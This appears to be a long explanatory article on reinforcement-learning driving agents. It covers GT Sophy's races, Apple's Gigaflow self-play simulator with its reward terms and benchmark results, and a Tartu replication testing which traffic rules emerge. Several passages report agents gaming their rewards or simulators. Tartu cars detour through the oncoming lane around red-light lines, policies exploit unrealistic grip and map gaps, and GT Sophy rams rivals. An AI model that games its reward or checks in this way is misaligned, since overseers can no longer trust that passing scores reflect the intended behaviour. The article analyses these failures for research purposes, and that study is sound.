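The same players returned on 21 October, and GT Sophy won by 104 to 52, taking the top two places in every race. At Sarthe it used a policy chosen for the crowded start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first tight bends and fell to last place before recovering to win. GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The result shows how much faster GT Sophy had become, but it is weaker evidence of fairer racing.

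Sophy was also still weak at strategy. It tended to pass at the first opportunity on a straight, which could leave its rival enough room to pass it back. It also tried to overtake cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. This may be partly due to its discount factor of 0.9896 per tenth of a second, which reduces a reward ten seconds away to about 35 per cent of its value and one a minute away to only 0.2 per cent.

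### What drivers learned from it

The players' comments after the July event were mostly about GT Sophy's lines through corners. Igor Fraga said drivers usually give up some speed on the way into a corner to get a good exit, but GT Sophy carried more speed in and left at least as fast. He said of this line, "it was not a possibility before because we never realized it". Emily Jones noticed that she braked later than GT Sophy for the first corner but lost to it on the way out, so she decided to copy it. After seeing GT Sophy's line, Valerio Gallo improved his best lap at Lago Maggiore from 114.466 seconds to 114.181, slightly faster than the GT Sophy lap of 114.249 that had beaten him. He may have improved through practice anyway.

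GT Sophy also overtook in inventive ways. On one corner, two human drivers protected the inside, and two GT Sophy cars passed them both on different lines. Yamanaka said there was a lot to learn from the agent, but the published comments don't describe any player adopting a particular overtaking move from it.

### Gran Turismo 7 and newer research

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts GT Sophy's trial release in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 and its permanent addition that November. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion, and the agent can now drive well over 500 cars. For these versions, Sony AI aims to give players of all levels an enjoyable race instead of making the agent win by as much as possible.

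A real car has to sense where its rivals are, whereas a game can supply their exact positions. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained an agent that drives using only a small forward camera image and measurements of its own motion. Only its critic, during training, could use exact track and opponent data. A memory in the network helps the agent track cars that have left the picture. Starting last against 19 of the game's computer drivers, it won by larger margins than a former world champion on two tracks and beat most of the champion's margins at Sarthe. However, it spent more time in contact with other cars at Sarthe than the champion did, and it never raced against people.

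Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had language models write the reward function from a short request to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Over four rounds, the system trained agents on several candidate rewards, picked the best agent and revised its reward. The researchers disqualified any final agent that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. When a person commented on the best agent after each round, all ten runs passed this test and three beat GT Sophy's average finishing place. Without these comments, only three of ten runs passed. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so current ones may need less help. People who knew the game agreed with each other only 79 per cent of the time on which of two agents better fitted the request, which limits how well any model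 can match human judgement here.

Aggression and timidity can also be deliberate settings. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned reward weights from 118 comparisons between more and less aggressive drives, then trained new agents with them:

| Style | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Compared with the default agent |
|---|---|---|---|
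| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and more driving off the track, but no significant gain in finishing place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions and overtaking attempts, and a worse finishing place |

The aggressive agents lost time when contact made them spin or when they ran onto slippery ground, so too much aggression did not even help them win, at least against the game's computer drivers.

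### What a race leaves out

A racetrack has no pedestrians, cyclists, oncoming traffic or junctions, and everyone on it has chosen to race. Drivers on the road must follow traffic law as well as etiquette, so a reward for city driving, such as Gigaflow's, also needs terms for rules such as stopping at red lights. The balance between aggression and timidity changes too. A passenger gains little when the car overtakes one more vehicle, so there is reason to penalise contact far more heavily than Sony AI did. But a car that treats every nearby vehicle as a threat may never manage to join a busy road.

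The biggest difference from real driving is that nobody gets hurt in a video game. The GT Sophy car that crashed at the start in October lost a few seconds and still won. A week before the event, Sony AI raced its agents against people, saw them ram their opponents' cars, and had time to change the reward. Developers of real self-driving cars need to find such faults before the cars drive near anyone they could injure.

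## Gigaflow: city driving learned without human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple wrote Gigaflow, a city driving simulator that runs 360,000 times faster than real time, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Sony AI, by contrast, could train GT Sophy only as fast as its consoles could run Gran Turismo. Gigaflow's cars learned through self-play on synthetic maps, without recordings of human drivers. A single trained policy then beat the best specialised systems on three public driving benchmarks.

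### Eight maps and one shared network

The eight maps come from CARLA, the simulator in which Sisask and colleagues later tested their Tartu policy. They contain 136 km of lanes in total, and the Apple team stretched, skewed and mirrored them to make 128 variants. Mirroring a town with right-hand traffic produces one with left-hand traffic, so the policy has to follow the direction of the lanes, because always keeping right would fail in some variants.

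Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, each with a random starting place, a random destination and up to three waypoints. Jams, merges and near misses arise unscripted because many drivers are trying to reach different places at once. The road users range in size from a pedestrian to a seven-metre truck, but they all move according to the same simplified model of a car, as *SHRED* points out, so a pedestrian is in effect a tiny car that can turn sharply.

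Every 0.3 seconds, the policy picks one of twelve actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. It receives lists of numbers describing its own motion and size, the lanes ahead and their distance from its next goal, the road edges, any stop lines and traffic lights, and the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres. It doesn't receive other drivers' destinations. It has no memory and, unlike AlphaGo Zero, no search, so it chooses each action from its current observations alone.

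The same network controls every road user. It has three million parameters, few enough for one eight-GPU machine to run 38,400 worlds at once. A full training run covers a trillion decisions and 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000.

### How the policy learns

Gigaflow uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It repeats four steps:

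1. Every road user drives for 128 time steps, about 38 seconds, using the current policy.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that a driver can expect from each situation. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected.
3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
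4. The algorithm throws the experience away and collects more with the new policy.

In an invented example, a car approaches a junction and the critic expects a return of 2.0. The car brakes, loses 0.05 points for discomfort and reaches a situation that the critic values at 2.3. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999, the advantage of braking is

−0.05 + 0.999 × 2.3 − 2.0 ≈ 0.25.

Braking therefore becomes more likely. (Gigaflow blends this one-step estimate with estimates over longer periods.) PPO also limits how far the policy can move in response to one batch of experience. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one and A is its advantage, training maximises the average of

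min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If the car used to brake with a probability of 0.10, training gains by raising this to 0.12 but gains nothing by going further. Without such a limit, a few lucky outcomes could ruin a policy that had taken days to learn.

Most driving is uneventful, and the critic eventually predicts it almost perfectly. Decisions on a clear, straight road then have an advantage close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to learning but still take time to process. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard every decision whose advantage, positive or negative, is less than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest. This removes about 80 per cent of the experience and makes training 2.3 times faster. The filter also improved the policy. In shorter test runs without it, the policy levelled off at a much lower score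 on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its destinations in time.

### The nine reward terms

Gigaflow's reward is the sum of nine terms. The weights of six of them vary from driver to driver.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 point |
| Collision | Any contact, with an extra 0.1 points per metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
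| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Hard acceleration, hard cornering or sudden changes in either | 0 to 0.1 per time step for each |
| Lane | Driving against the lane's direction, or away from the driver's preferred position in it | 0.00025 to 0.025 for direction, 0.00025 to 0.0075 for position |
| Speed | Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 metres per second | 0.0025 per second |
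| Reversing | Driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Every second in which the car isn't stationary | 0.000025 per second |

The paper's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the formula covers only red lights. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the system, noticed the conflict and could not be sure which was right.

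The speed term could have caused the same problem as the targets in CoastRunners, because it isn't potential-based and a car can keep collecting it by driving around the block forever. But with Gigaflow's discount factor, an endless drive earns only about 0.75 points from the speed term and at most another 0.2 from staying well placed in the lane. Reaching a single waypoint earns 1 point, so a car would do better to arrive even if it had to give up all the other reward on arrival.

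### Filling the roads with different drivers

Sony AI spent a long time looking for a collision penalty that made its agent neither too aggressive nor too timid. With Gigaflow, designers do not have to choose one before training. At the start of each episode, Gigaflow draws each driver's reward weights at random from the ranges in the table and gives them to the policy as part of its input, a technique called reward conditioning. One network learns to drive under all of these rewards, and the designers can then choose a driving style by setting the weights, without further training.

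The ranges are wide enough to produce very different drivers. One driver loses 1 point for hitting another car at 10 metres per second, the same as for missing a waypoint, while another loses 4 points for the same collision. The penalty for driving against the traffic at that speed for ten seconds ranges from 0.0025 to 2.75 points. So most drivers stay on their own side, but a few will drive the wrong way if it gets them to their destination sooner, and others run red lights.

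Drivers know their own weights but not anyone else's, so the policy has to be ready for a car approaching a red light to either stop or keep going. The team also deliberately made some drivers worse. Up to 5 per cent occasionally fail to notice other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Training leaves out these drivers' experience so that the policy doesn't learn from their mistakes, but the other drivers still have to avoid them.

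To find which weights mattered most, the team tried 200 random settings in scenes from real cities. The driver's preferred position in the lane had the largest effect, partly because it influenced which lane the car chose. A low comfort weight led to sharper turns, and a low weight for lane direction made U-turns towards a goal behind the car more likely.

This variety seems to be important for driving among unfamiliar drivers. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies through self-play with fixed rewards for up to 100 billion steps, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. These policies rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. They caused about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple traffic formula, and more training did not steadily reduce that number. Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning an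 effective remedy, but they did not train a policy at Gigaflow's scale to test it.

### Why a discounted driver runs red lights

Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light, and the rewards beyond it are worth V points if it goes now. If it waits n time steps, discounting reduces their value to γⁿV. If it goes now, it keeps the full V but pays a penalty p. Ignoring the risk of a crash, the driver does better by running the light when

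V − p > γⁿV, or p < V(1 − γⁿ).

The right-hand side is the value lost by waiting. In Gigaflow, γ is 0.999 and a time step lasts 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait is about 33 steps. A driver with three goals still to reach might have a V of about 3:

| Wait | Value remaining (γⁿ) | Smallest penalty that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 96.7% | 0.10 |
| 30 seconds | 90.5% | 0.29 |
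| 1 minute | 81.9% | 0.54 |
| 2 minutes | 67.0% | 0.99 |

Gigaflow draws each driver's red-light penalty uniformly between 0 and 1, so the last column also gives the share of drivers who would gain by running the light. That share is about 10 per cent for a ten-second wait and 54 per cent for a one-minute wait. At just over two minutes, even a driver with the highest penalty would gain by running the light.

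Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training, so drivers with a high penalty for running a light never learn that doing so can be worthwhile. In the benchmarks, the policy also waited at much longer lights, which the team attributes to its reactive nature. It has no memory, so a car that has waited for a minute acts the same as one that has just stopped. A policy with memory might learn that no red light lasts more than ten seconds and treat a longer one as broken.

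The designers also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, to make them more willing to wait at lights and junctions. If a waiting car lost c points per second for T seconds, it would run the light when p < V(1 − γⁿ) + cT, so stopping it would take a larger penalty p. At the published weight, the car would lose only 0.00025 points in ten seconds, about 400 times less than it loses from discounting. Switching off the time penalty therefore encourages waiting only slightly, and the ten-second cap must account for nearly all of the effect.

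### What emerged, and how long it took

At several stages of training, the team tested the policy on a highway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. The table follows Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, except for the training times, which are estimated from the system's usual speed of 1.2 million decisions per second.

| Decisions in training | Approximate time | Behaviour at the obstruction |
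|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 1 hour | Cars begin to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2 hours | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes get through |
| 100 billion | 1 day | All cars get through reliably |

By the last of these stages, the cars had driven about 90 million km. They took longer to learn a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights. At first only the cars turning right succeeded. The others gradually learned to turn left across oncoming traffic and to make U-turns, and all of them did so reliably after a trillion decisions, or 1.6 billion km.

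Nobody gave the cars a reward for merging or for any other manoeuvre. They merged because a car that never merges doesn't reach its goal, and one that merges carelessly crashes. The same pressures produced other skills:

- When the team blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the car took another route. Its drive to the goal normally lasted about 20 seconds, so it was responding to a problem well before reaching it.
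- A car with a goal behind it made a three-point turn if the oncoming car stopped. Otherwise it drove around the block.
- A car briefly entered the oncoming lane to get away from a tailgater that was speeding up.
- With the same goal, a small car made a U-turn, while a longer one made a three-point turn.

These behaviors are easier to accept as real skills than the box surfing in hide-and-seek, because they don't seem to depend on impossible physics. But Gigaflow's cars move according to a simplified model, and a real car on a wet road might not be able to escape a tailgater in the same way.

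### When bugs cause most of the crashes

As the policy improved, a growing share of the remaining crashes came from errors in the simulator. Suppose a bug causes a false crash every 100,000 km. When the policy causes a real crash every 10,000 km, the bug accounts for 9 per cent of all crashes. Once the policy improves to one real crash every 3 million km, the bug's share rises to 97 per cent.

Many of the remaining off-road incidents came from gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. A car counted as off-road if one of its corners landed in a gap. The team fixed this by treating any point within 15 cm of the road surface as part of the road.

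The policy can also exploit the opposite kind of error, a missed crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 6 metres in one time step, so a program that only compared positions at each step could let it jump through a pedestrian. Gigaflow therefore also checks the paths of each vehicle's corners between steps.

Finding the bugs took a lot of human work. The team trained many policies to a high standard, then watched videos of their crashes to separate bad decisions from programming errors. It also built tools to replay rare failures, and a stripped-down simulator that could train a policy in under 20 minutes. Each round of fixes improved both training and the benchmark results.

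### Three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on all three benchmarks, without further training on any of them:

| Benchmark | Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 1,118 short scenes from recorded city driving | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 44,097 eight-second scenes from recorded driving | 99.2 | 94.3 |

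The CARLA figures average three sets of routes. Waymax has no overall score, so the team devised one that combines progress with the share of scenes free of collisions and off-road driving. Gigaflow's lead on Waymax doesn't depend much on this formula, since it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for the best earlier system.

These tests are all zero-shot, but nuPlan and Waymax test generalisation better than CARLA does. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so only the hazards and the other drivers' behaviour were new there. nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real cities, and nuPlan includes left-hand traffic in Singapore.

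The team also sorted every collision in nuPlan and Waymax by cause:

| Cause | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| The scene began with a collision, or faulty data placed something inside the car | 9 | 78 |
| A pedestrian or another vehicle caused it | 6 | 104 |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided it | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 187 |

Many of these collisions are clearly the benchmark's fault, because the crash has already happened when the scene starts. The nuPlan collisions in the middle row are more debatable. Four of the six involved pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into a car that had stopped or was trying to avoid them, but the other two happened because other vehicles ran red lights. The team had put red-light runners on Gigaflow's roads so that the policy would learn to cope with them. Its stated aim was a defensive driver that stays safe without others' cooperation,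 and another car's violation is a weaker excuse for such a driver. The team was also judging its own system, though it published videos of every incident so that others can check. nuPlan's automatic fault rule did assign the policy some blame, giving it 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

The breakdown of CARLA infractions is less complete. The team attributes 33 per cent to gridlock among CARLA's own cars, 20 per cent to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and 16 per cent to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights, but states no cause for the other 31 per cent.

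The difficulty of a benchmark also affects how much a score on it means. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan test, only 1.7 points below Gigaflow. That planner scores about 42 on InterPlan, a harder version with construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers. Gigaflow has no published score on InterPlan. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, trained a newer self-play system with a similar reward on real city maps and added many such hazards to its training. It scored 94.2 on nuPlan and 70.9 on InterPlan, which suggests that the general approach can handle unusual situations if designers include them in the simulator.

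The Apple team also calls Gigaflow's driving "naturalistic", but its score on a Waymo test is modest evidence for this. The test measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62, ahead of several systems that learned from human data. Recorded human driving scores 0.72, and road users that never move score 0.50.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

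Gigaflow's cars drove an average of over 3 million km, or about 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco. Gigaflow's figure is 3.6 times the first and 121 times the second.

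The two human figures already differ by a factor of 33, so the comparison depends a great deal on where people drive and which crashes count. In one respect it is unfair to Gigaflow, because people don't report every scrape to the police, whereas the simulator records the lightest touch. But the conditions of the test were very favourable:

- Every driver was a copy of the same policy with its weights set for safety, including the highest penalties for collisions and red lights. The reckless drivers from training were gone.
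- Each world had 50 vehicles instead of up to 150, and none was as small as a pedestrian.
- The cars made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and their movements no longer included random errors.
- Each car perceived itself as slightly larger than it was, which gave it a safety margin.
- Traffic lights followed CARLA's normal pattern instead of changing at random.

The cars also averaged only about 20 km/h, which follows from dividing 3 million km by 17.5 years.

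The Waymax results suggest how much the policy's safety record depends on which other cars are on the road. The 44,097 scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving. Counting only the five collisions that the team considered avoidable, the policy caused one about every 20 hours. Among its own copies, it had an incident about every 153,000 hours, which is several thousand times less often. Waymax is an unusually harsh test, with perception errors and cars that sometimes swerve for no reason, so the rate in ordinary traffic could be far from both figures. But the 3 million km figure measures how safely Gigaflow's cars drive among each other, and can't be used to estimate how often one would crash among people.

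The test also involved no cameras or real cars. The simulator gave each driver the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They trained a teacher with an adapted version of Gigaflow's method, used it to train a second policy that drives from images, and adapted that policy to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator, the second policy completed about half of its routes on average. This was slightly better than the other systems they tested, but it shows how much harder driving becomes when a policy has to work from images. The Apple team acknowledges that its own work was entirely in simulation, and that nobody can make claims about real roads until the policy has been transferred to them.

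### How minimal are the rules?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their reward function as "minimalistic" and say they did not "design delicate reward terms". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, where they use Gigaflow as an example of labour-intensive reward engineering, with "nine individually tuned reward terms" and heavy randomisation. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers, so the criticism does not come only from rivals.

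The Apple team has a point, because none of the nine reward terms describes how to merge, overtake or turn left, and the policy learned all three. "Individually tuned" is also a little unfair, because the weights of six terms vary widely during training. The reward still works when the collision penalty is anywhere between 0 and 3, so it can't be very sensitive to the exact weights.

However, the designers had to choose those ranges. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that reward conditioning moves the design effort from choosing weights to choosing how to distribute them. The designers also decided how often drivers should be inattentive, how long red lights should last and how many traffic lights should be out of order. In 20 per cent of episodes, for example, none work. Some of these choices correct problems that the reward would otherwise cause, as the ten-second cap does. The team did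 use an automated search to set some of the training and simulator parameters.

Results with simpler rewards suggest that the extra terms are useful. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one policy with rewards only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It scored 67 on nuPlan, losing points mainly for driving uncomfortably and leaving too little time to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues used a similar reward and found that their cars drove very fast and swerved around other traffic. They attribute this to discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, and fixed much of it with a small amount of human data instead of more reward terms.

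But a simpler reward than Gigaflow's can also work well. *CaRL* (2025) rewards a car mainly for the share of its route it completes, and reduces this reward or ends the episode when the car breaks a rule. Wu and colleagues list CaRL's nuPlan score as 90.6, about three points below Gigaflow's. The systems also differ in training and scale, so we can't tell from the scores how much each reward term contributes.

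"Minimal" fairly describes what Gigaflow's designers specified about manoeuvres such as merging, but not the system as a whole. The designers still decided how bad a crash is compared with a missed waypoint, how much passenger discomfort to allow, and what share of simulated drivers would have an incentive to run red lights.

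## A replication in Tartu: which traffic rules emerged and which did not

Gigaflow's benchmark scores don't reliably show whether it obeys traffic rules. nuPlan, for example, doesn't penalize running a red light. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, looked at traffic rules much more closely when they tried to build a similar system. They hope to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained theirs on a detailed map of the city, using a fast driving simulator called PufferDrive.

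### A smaller system on a real map

| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Eight synthetic maps, 136 km of lanes | One real city, 436 km of lanes |
| Learning road users per world | Up to 150 | 32, in an area 200 metres square |
| Pedestrians | Controlled by the same policy as the cars | Follow fixed paths and react to nobody |
| Parameters, including the critic | 6 million | About 0.6 million |
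| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 57 or 630 years, depending on the network |

The team trained two networks, each for eight to ten days on a single GPU. The first, called Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's but has a memory. The second, a transformer, needs more computation per decision, so it completed only 57 years of driving in the time Deep Sets took to complete 630. Larger networks had made little difference in early experiments.

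The reward function follows Gigaflow's closely, including the random weights for each driver, but has no term for stop signs or yield signs. The Tartu map marks both with the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team treated every such line as a yield sign, where a car has to stop only to give way.

In early experiments the cars took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, because PufferDrive put no limit on the tyres' grip. The fastest possible speed in a curve of radius r is

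v = √(μgr),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With μ = 1 and a radius of 10 metres, this is 9.9 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Taking the same curve at 60 km/h would need almost three times as much grip. Like the box-surfing seekers, these cars were exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics, and the team corrected the physics instead of adding a penalty. Each car now has a random μ between 0.7 and 1.3, which the policy can't observe, and a car that enters a curve too fast runs wide. That range covers dry roads but not the snow and ice of an Estonian winter.

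The team also varied the strength of each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond less directly to the controls.

### A score of 29 against 93

The transformer scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's main test routes, and Gigaflow scored 93. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* define the score for a route as the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs three red lights scores 100 × 0.7³, or about 34.

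| Main test routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Deep Sets scored as well as the transformer although it covered much less of each route and hit more vehicles. This happened because, under the scoring formula, a car that breaks down early has fewer chances to lose points. CARLA later replaced the formula because it had made stopping early a good strategy.

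The transformer lost far more points by breaking traffic rules than by crashing. At its average rates, running red lights cuts the score by about 54% per kilometre and running stop signs by about 15%, while all collisions together cut it by about 6%. Its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's across CARLA's three sets of routes.

The two policies also failed to finish many routes. They took a wrong direction at a junction in 45 per cent of the runs and got stuck in 17 per cent. Sometimes a car pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming car, and both braked and never moved again. The gap with Gigaflow was much smaller on Waymax, where other cars follow a simple traffic formula and traffic rules get less emphasis. The transformer crashed or left the road in 3.7 per cent of scenes there, compared with 0.8 per cent for Gigaflow.

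### Driving round a red light

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the transformer's red-light violations. In about 18 of them (16 per cent), the car had driven round the red line through the oncoming lane. The line spans only the lane entering the junction, and in training a car is penalised only if it touches the line, so the detour lets it reach its next waypoint sooner without that penalty.

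The reward function only mildly penalizes driving on the wrong side. A driver with the highest weights loses 1 point for touching the red line and about 0.25 points for each second spent driving against the traffic. Half of the drivers in training lose no more than 0.025 points per second for driving against the traffic. A short detour therefore loses far fewer points than crossing the line, and it also scores better than waiting if the light stays red for long enough. In the CARLA tests, the team set every penalty to its maximum, and the policy still took the detour.

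The other 84 per cent of the violations happened when the light turned red just after the car had crossed the line. The Tartu simulator, used for training, allows this, but CARLA, used for testing, counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes.

Under *What is running a red light?*, guidance from Prince George's County, Maryland, a driver who enters the intersection after the signal turns red has run the light, but one who is already in it has not. Some of the Tartu cars that crossed the line in time might therefore still have got a ticket there.

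If CARLA had counted only the cars that drove around the line, red-light penalties would have multiplied the transformer's score by about 0.88 per kilometre instead of 0.46. So a difference of a few metres in where a violation begins accounts for a large part of the gap between 29 and 93. Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations, which puzzles the Tartu team because, as far as they know, the two systems treat red lights in nearly the same way.

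### Four tests of everyday rules

The team then built situations on the Tartu map to test particular traffic rules and watched what the transformer did.

| Rule | Situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 | Correct in all but one |
| Give way when coming from a side road | 63 | The side-road car waited in 41% and went first in 59% |
| Let a waiting pedestrian cross | 64 | The car stopped in 39% |
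| Give way to a pedestrian who is already crossing | 64 | The car passed behind in 71%, stopped in 14% and drove across in front in 15% |

In the first test, the car started in the wrong lane and had to change lanes before turning. It usually did so almost immediately for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which could alarm the driver behind.

In the second test, both cars ran the same policy and would have collided if neither had slowed down. They never collided, but the car that should have waited went first more than half the time. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the policy favored the side road. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 encounters. Which car went first evidently depended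 on something other than the stop lines, perhaps the cars' speeds or the shape of the junction, but the study does not identify it.

The stop-sign violations in CARLA look much the same. In 62 per cent of the 117 that the team watched, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. The policy behaved as intended in these cases, because its designers had chosen to treat stop signs as yield signs. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

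Sisask and colleagues report that the policy yielded to 85 per cent of walking pedestrians, counting both stopping and passing behind as yielding. Most of these cars timed their arrival to miss someone who was going to keep walking. The policy yielded to 39 per cent of waiting pedestrians, which is a better measure of whether it had learned to give way at a crosswalk.

### Avoiding a crash and taking turns

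The policy learned to yield to pedestrians and to turn from the correct lane, though not perfectly in either case. A collision penalty is enough to teach a car to slow down for a person walking in front of it or steer behind them, because it loses points if it hits them. Turning from the wrong lane also risks a collision, because the car has to cut across other cars.

A collision penalty doesn't determine who goes first at a junction or at the narrow bridge. The policy learned that one car has to wait, but not that the stop line determines which one. Stopping for a pedestrian on the pavement delays the driver and benefits only the pedestrian, whose interests aren't part of the reward, so it's perhaps surprising that the cars stopped as often as they did.

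The near-perfect lane choice is weaker evidence of an emergent rule than it looks. In training, the team planned each car's route on a graph that connects two lanes only if a car can legally drive from one to the other. Each car had to pass within one to three metres of waypoints taken from this graph, so the policy's lane choice probably came partly from how the team laid out the routes.

An older experiment suggests that even arbitrary rules can emerge under the right conditions. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly and smoothly without crashing. At a crossroads, each car received a number showing the state of its traffic light, but the reward didn't depend on it. The cars still learned to stop at one number and go at another. Because the choice was arbitrary, the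 researchers had to watch each trained policy to find out which number meant red.

The cars obeyed the lights more when traffic was denser and when the team made their sensors worse by randomly deleting a share of each car's distance readings. A driver who sees everything can spot a gap and take it whatever the light shows, but one who sees poorly can't be sure the junction is clear, so it helps to know from the light when the others are likely to stop. Lanes also emerged more clearly when 25 or 50 per cent of the readings were missing, though at 75 per cent the cars learned badly.

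Pal and colleagues also found that the first car to arrive at a junction left first about 85 per cent of the time. Some of this would happen without any rule, since a car with a long head start will usually be gone before the next one arrives. The traffic-light result is also limited, because the cars in that test ran along fixed paths and could only speed up or slow down, so they could not have driven round a red line even if there had been a gap.

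The Tartu policy trained with perfect information about the cars around it, which may be why it never needed the stop lines. But a rule that emerges because drivers need to coordinate may not match the law. In Pal and colleagues' highway simulation, faster cars settled in the right-hand lane and slower cars in the left, the reverse of the custom in most countries that drive on the right.

### How strong is the evidence?

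The best evidence in the Tartu study is the test with the hidden stop lines. It compares the same policy with and without visible stop lines, so differences from Gigaflow can't explain the result. The test shows quite convincingly that this policy hardly uses stop lines, but not why. The policy might have learned to use them with a penalty, worse sensors or much more training, but the team did not vary these one at a time.

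The comparison with Gigaflow can't settle the question because the systems differ in too many ways. The transformer had less than 1 per cent of Gigaflow's driving experience and about a tenth of its parameters. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policy had never seen them. Nobody has published the same four tests for Gigaflow, so we don't know whether it gives way to the right car.

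Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about stop signs. The main text describes a penalty for running them, but the reward formula covers only red lights. In CARLA, Gigaflow ran between 0 and 0.03 stop signs per kilometre, depending on the routes, while the transformer ran between 0.64 and 2.13. If there was a penalty, this result fits the pattern seen in Tartu. If there was none, Gigaflow's cars learned to halt at stop signs without it, which would be strong evidence against the pattern.

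The second reading seems more likely. Stopping at an empty junction takes time and doesn't prevent a crash, so more training alone is unlikely to teach a policy to do it. It's also possible that the Apple team presented CARLA's stop signs to the policy as red lights when it connected the two simulators.

*SHRED*, the self-play system that trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, lists a similar limitation. Right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the reward leaves them out. Its developers had good reason to consider this, since they gave pedestrians their own reward and doubled a car's collision penalty for hitting one. Because this is a warning rather than a test result, it adds only a little to the Tartu evidence.

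### Proposed repairs

Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer, although network size made little difference in their early experiments. More training could well reduce collisions, but it won't close the loophole at red lights.

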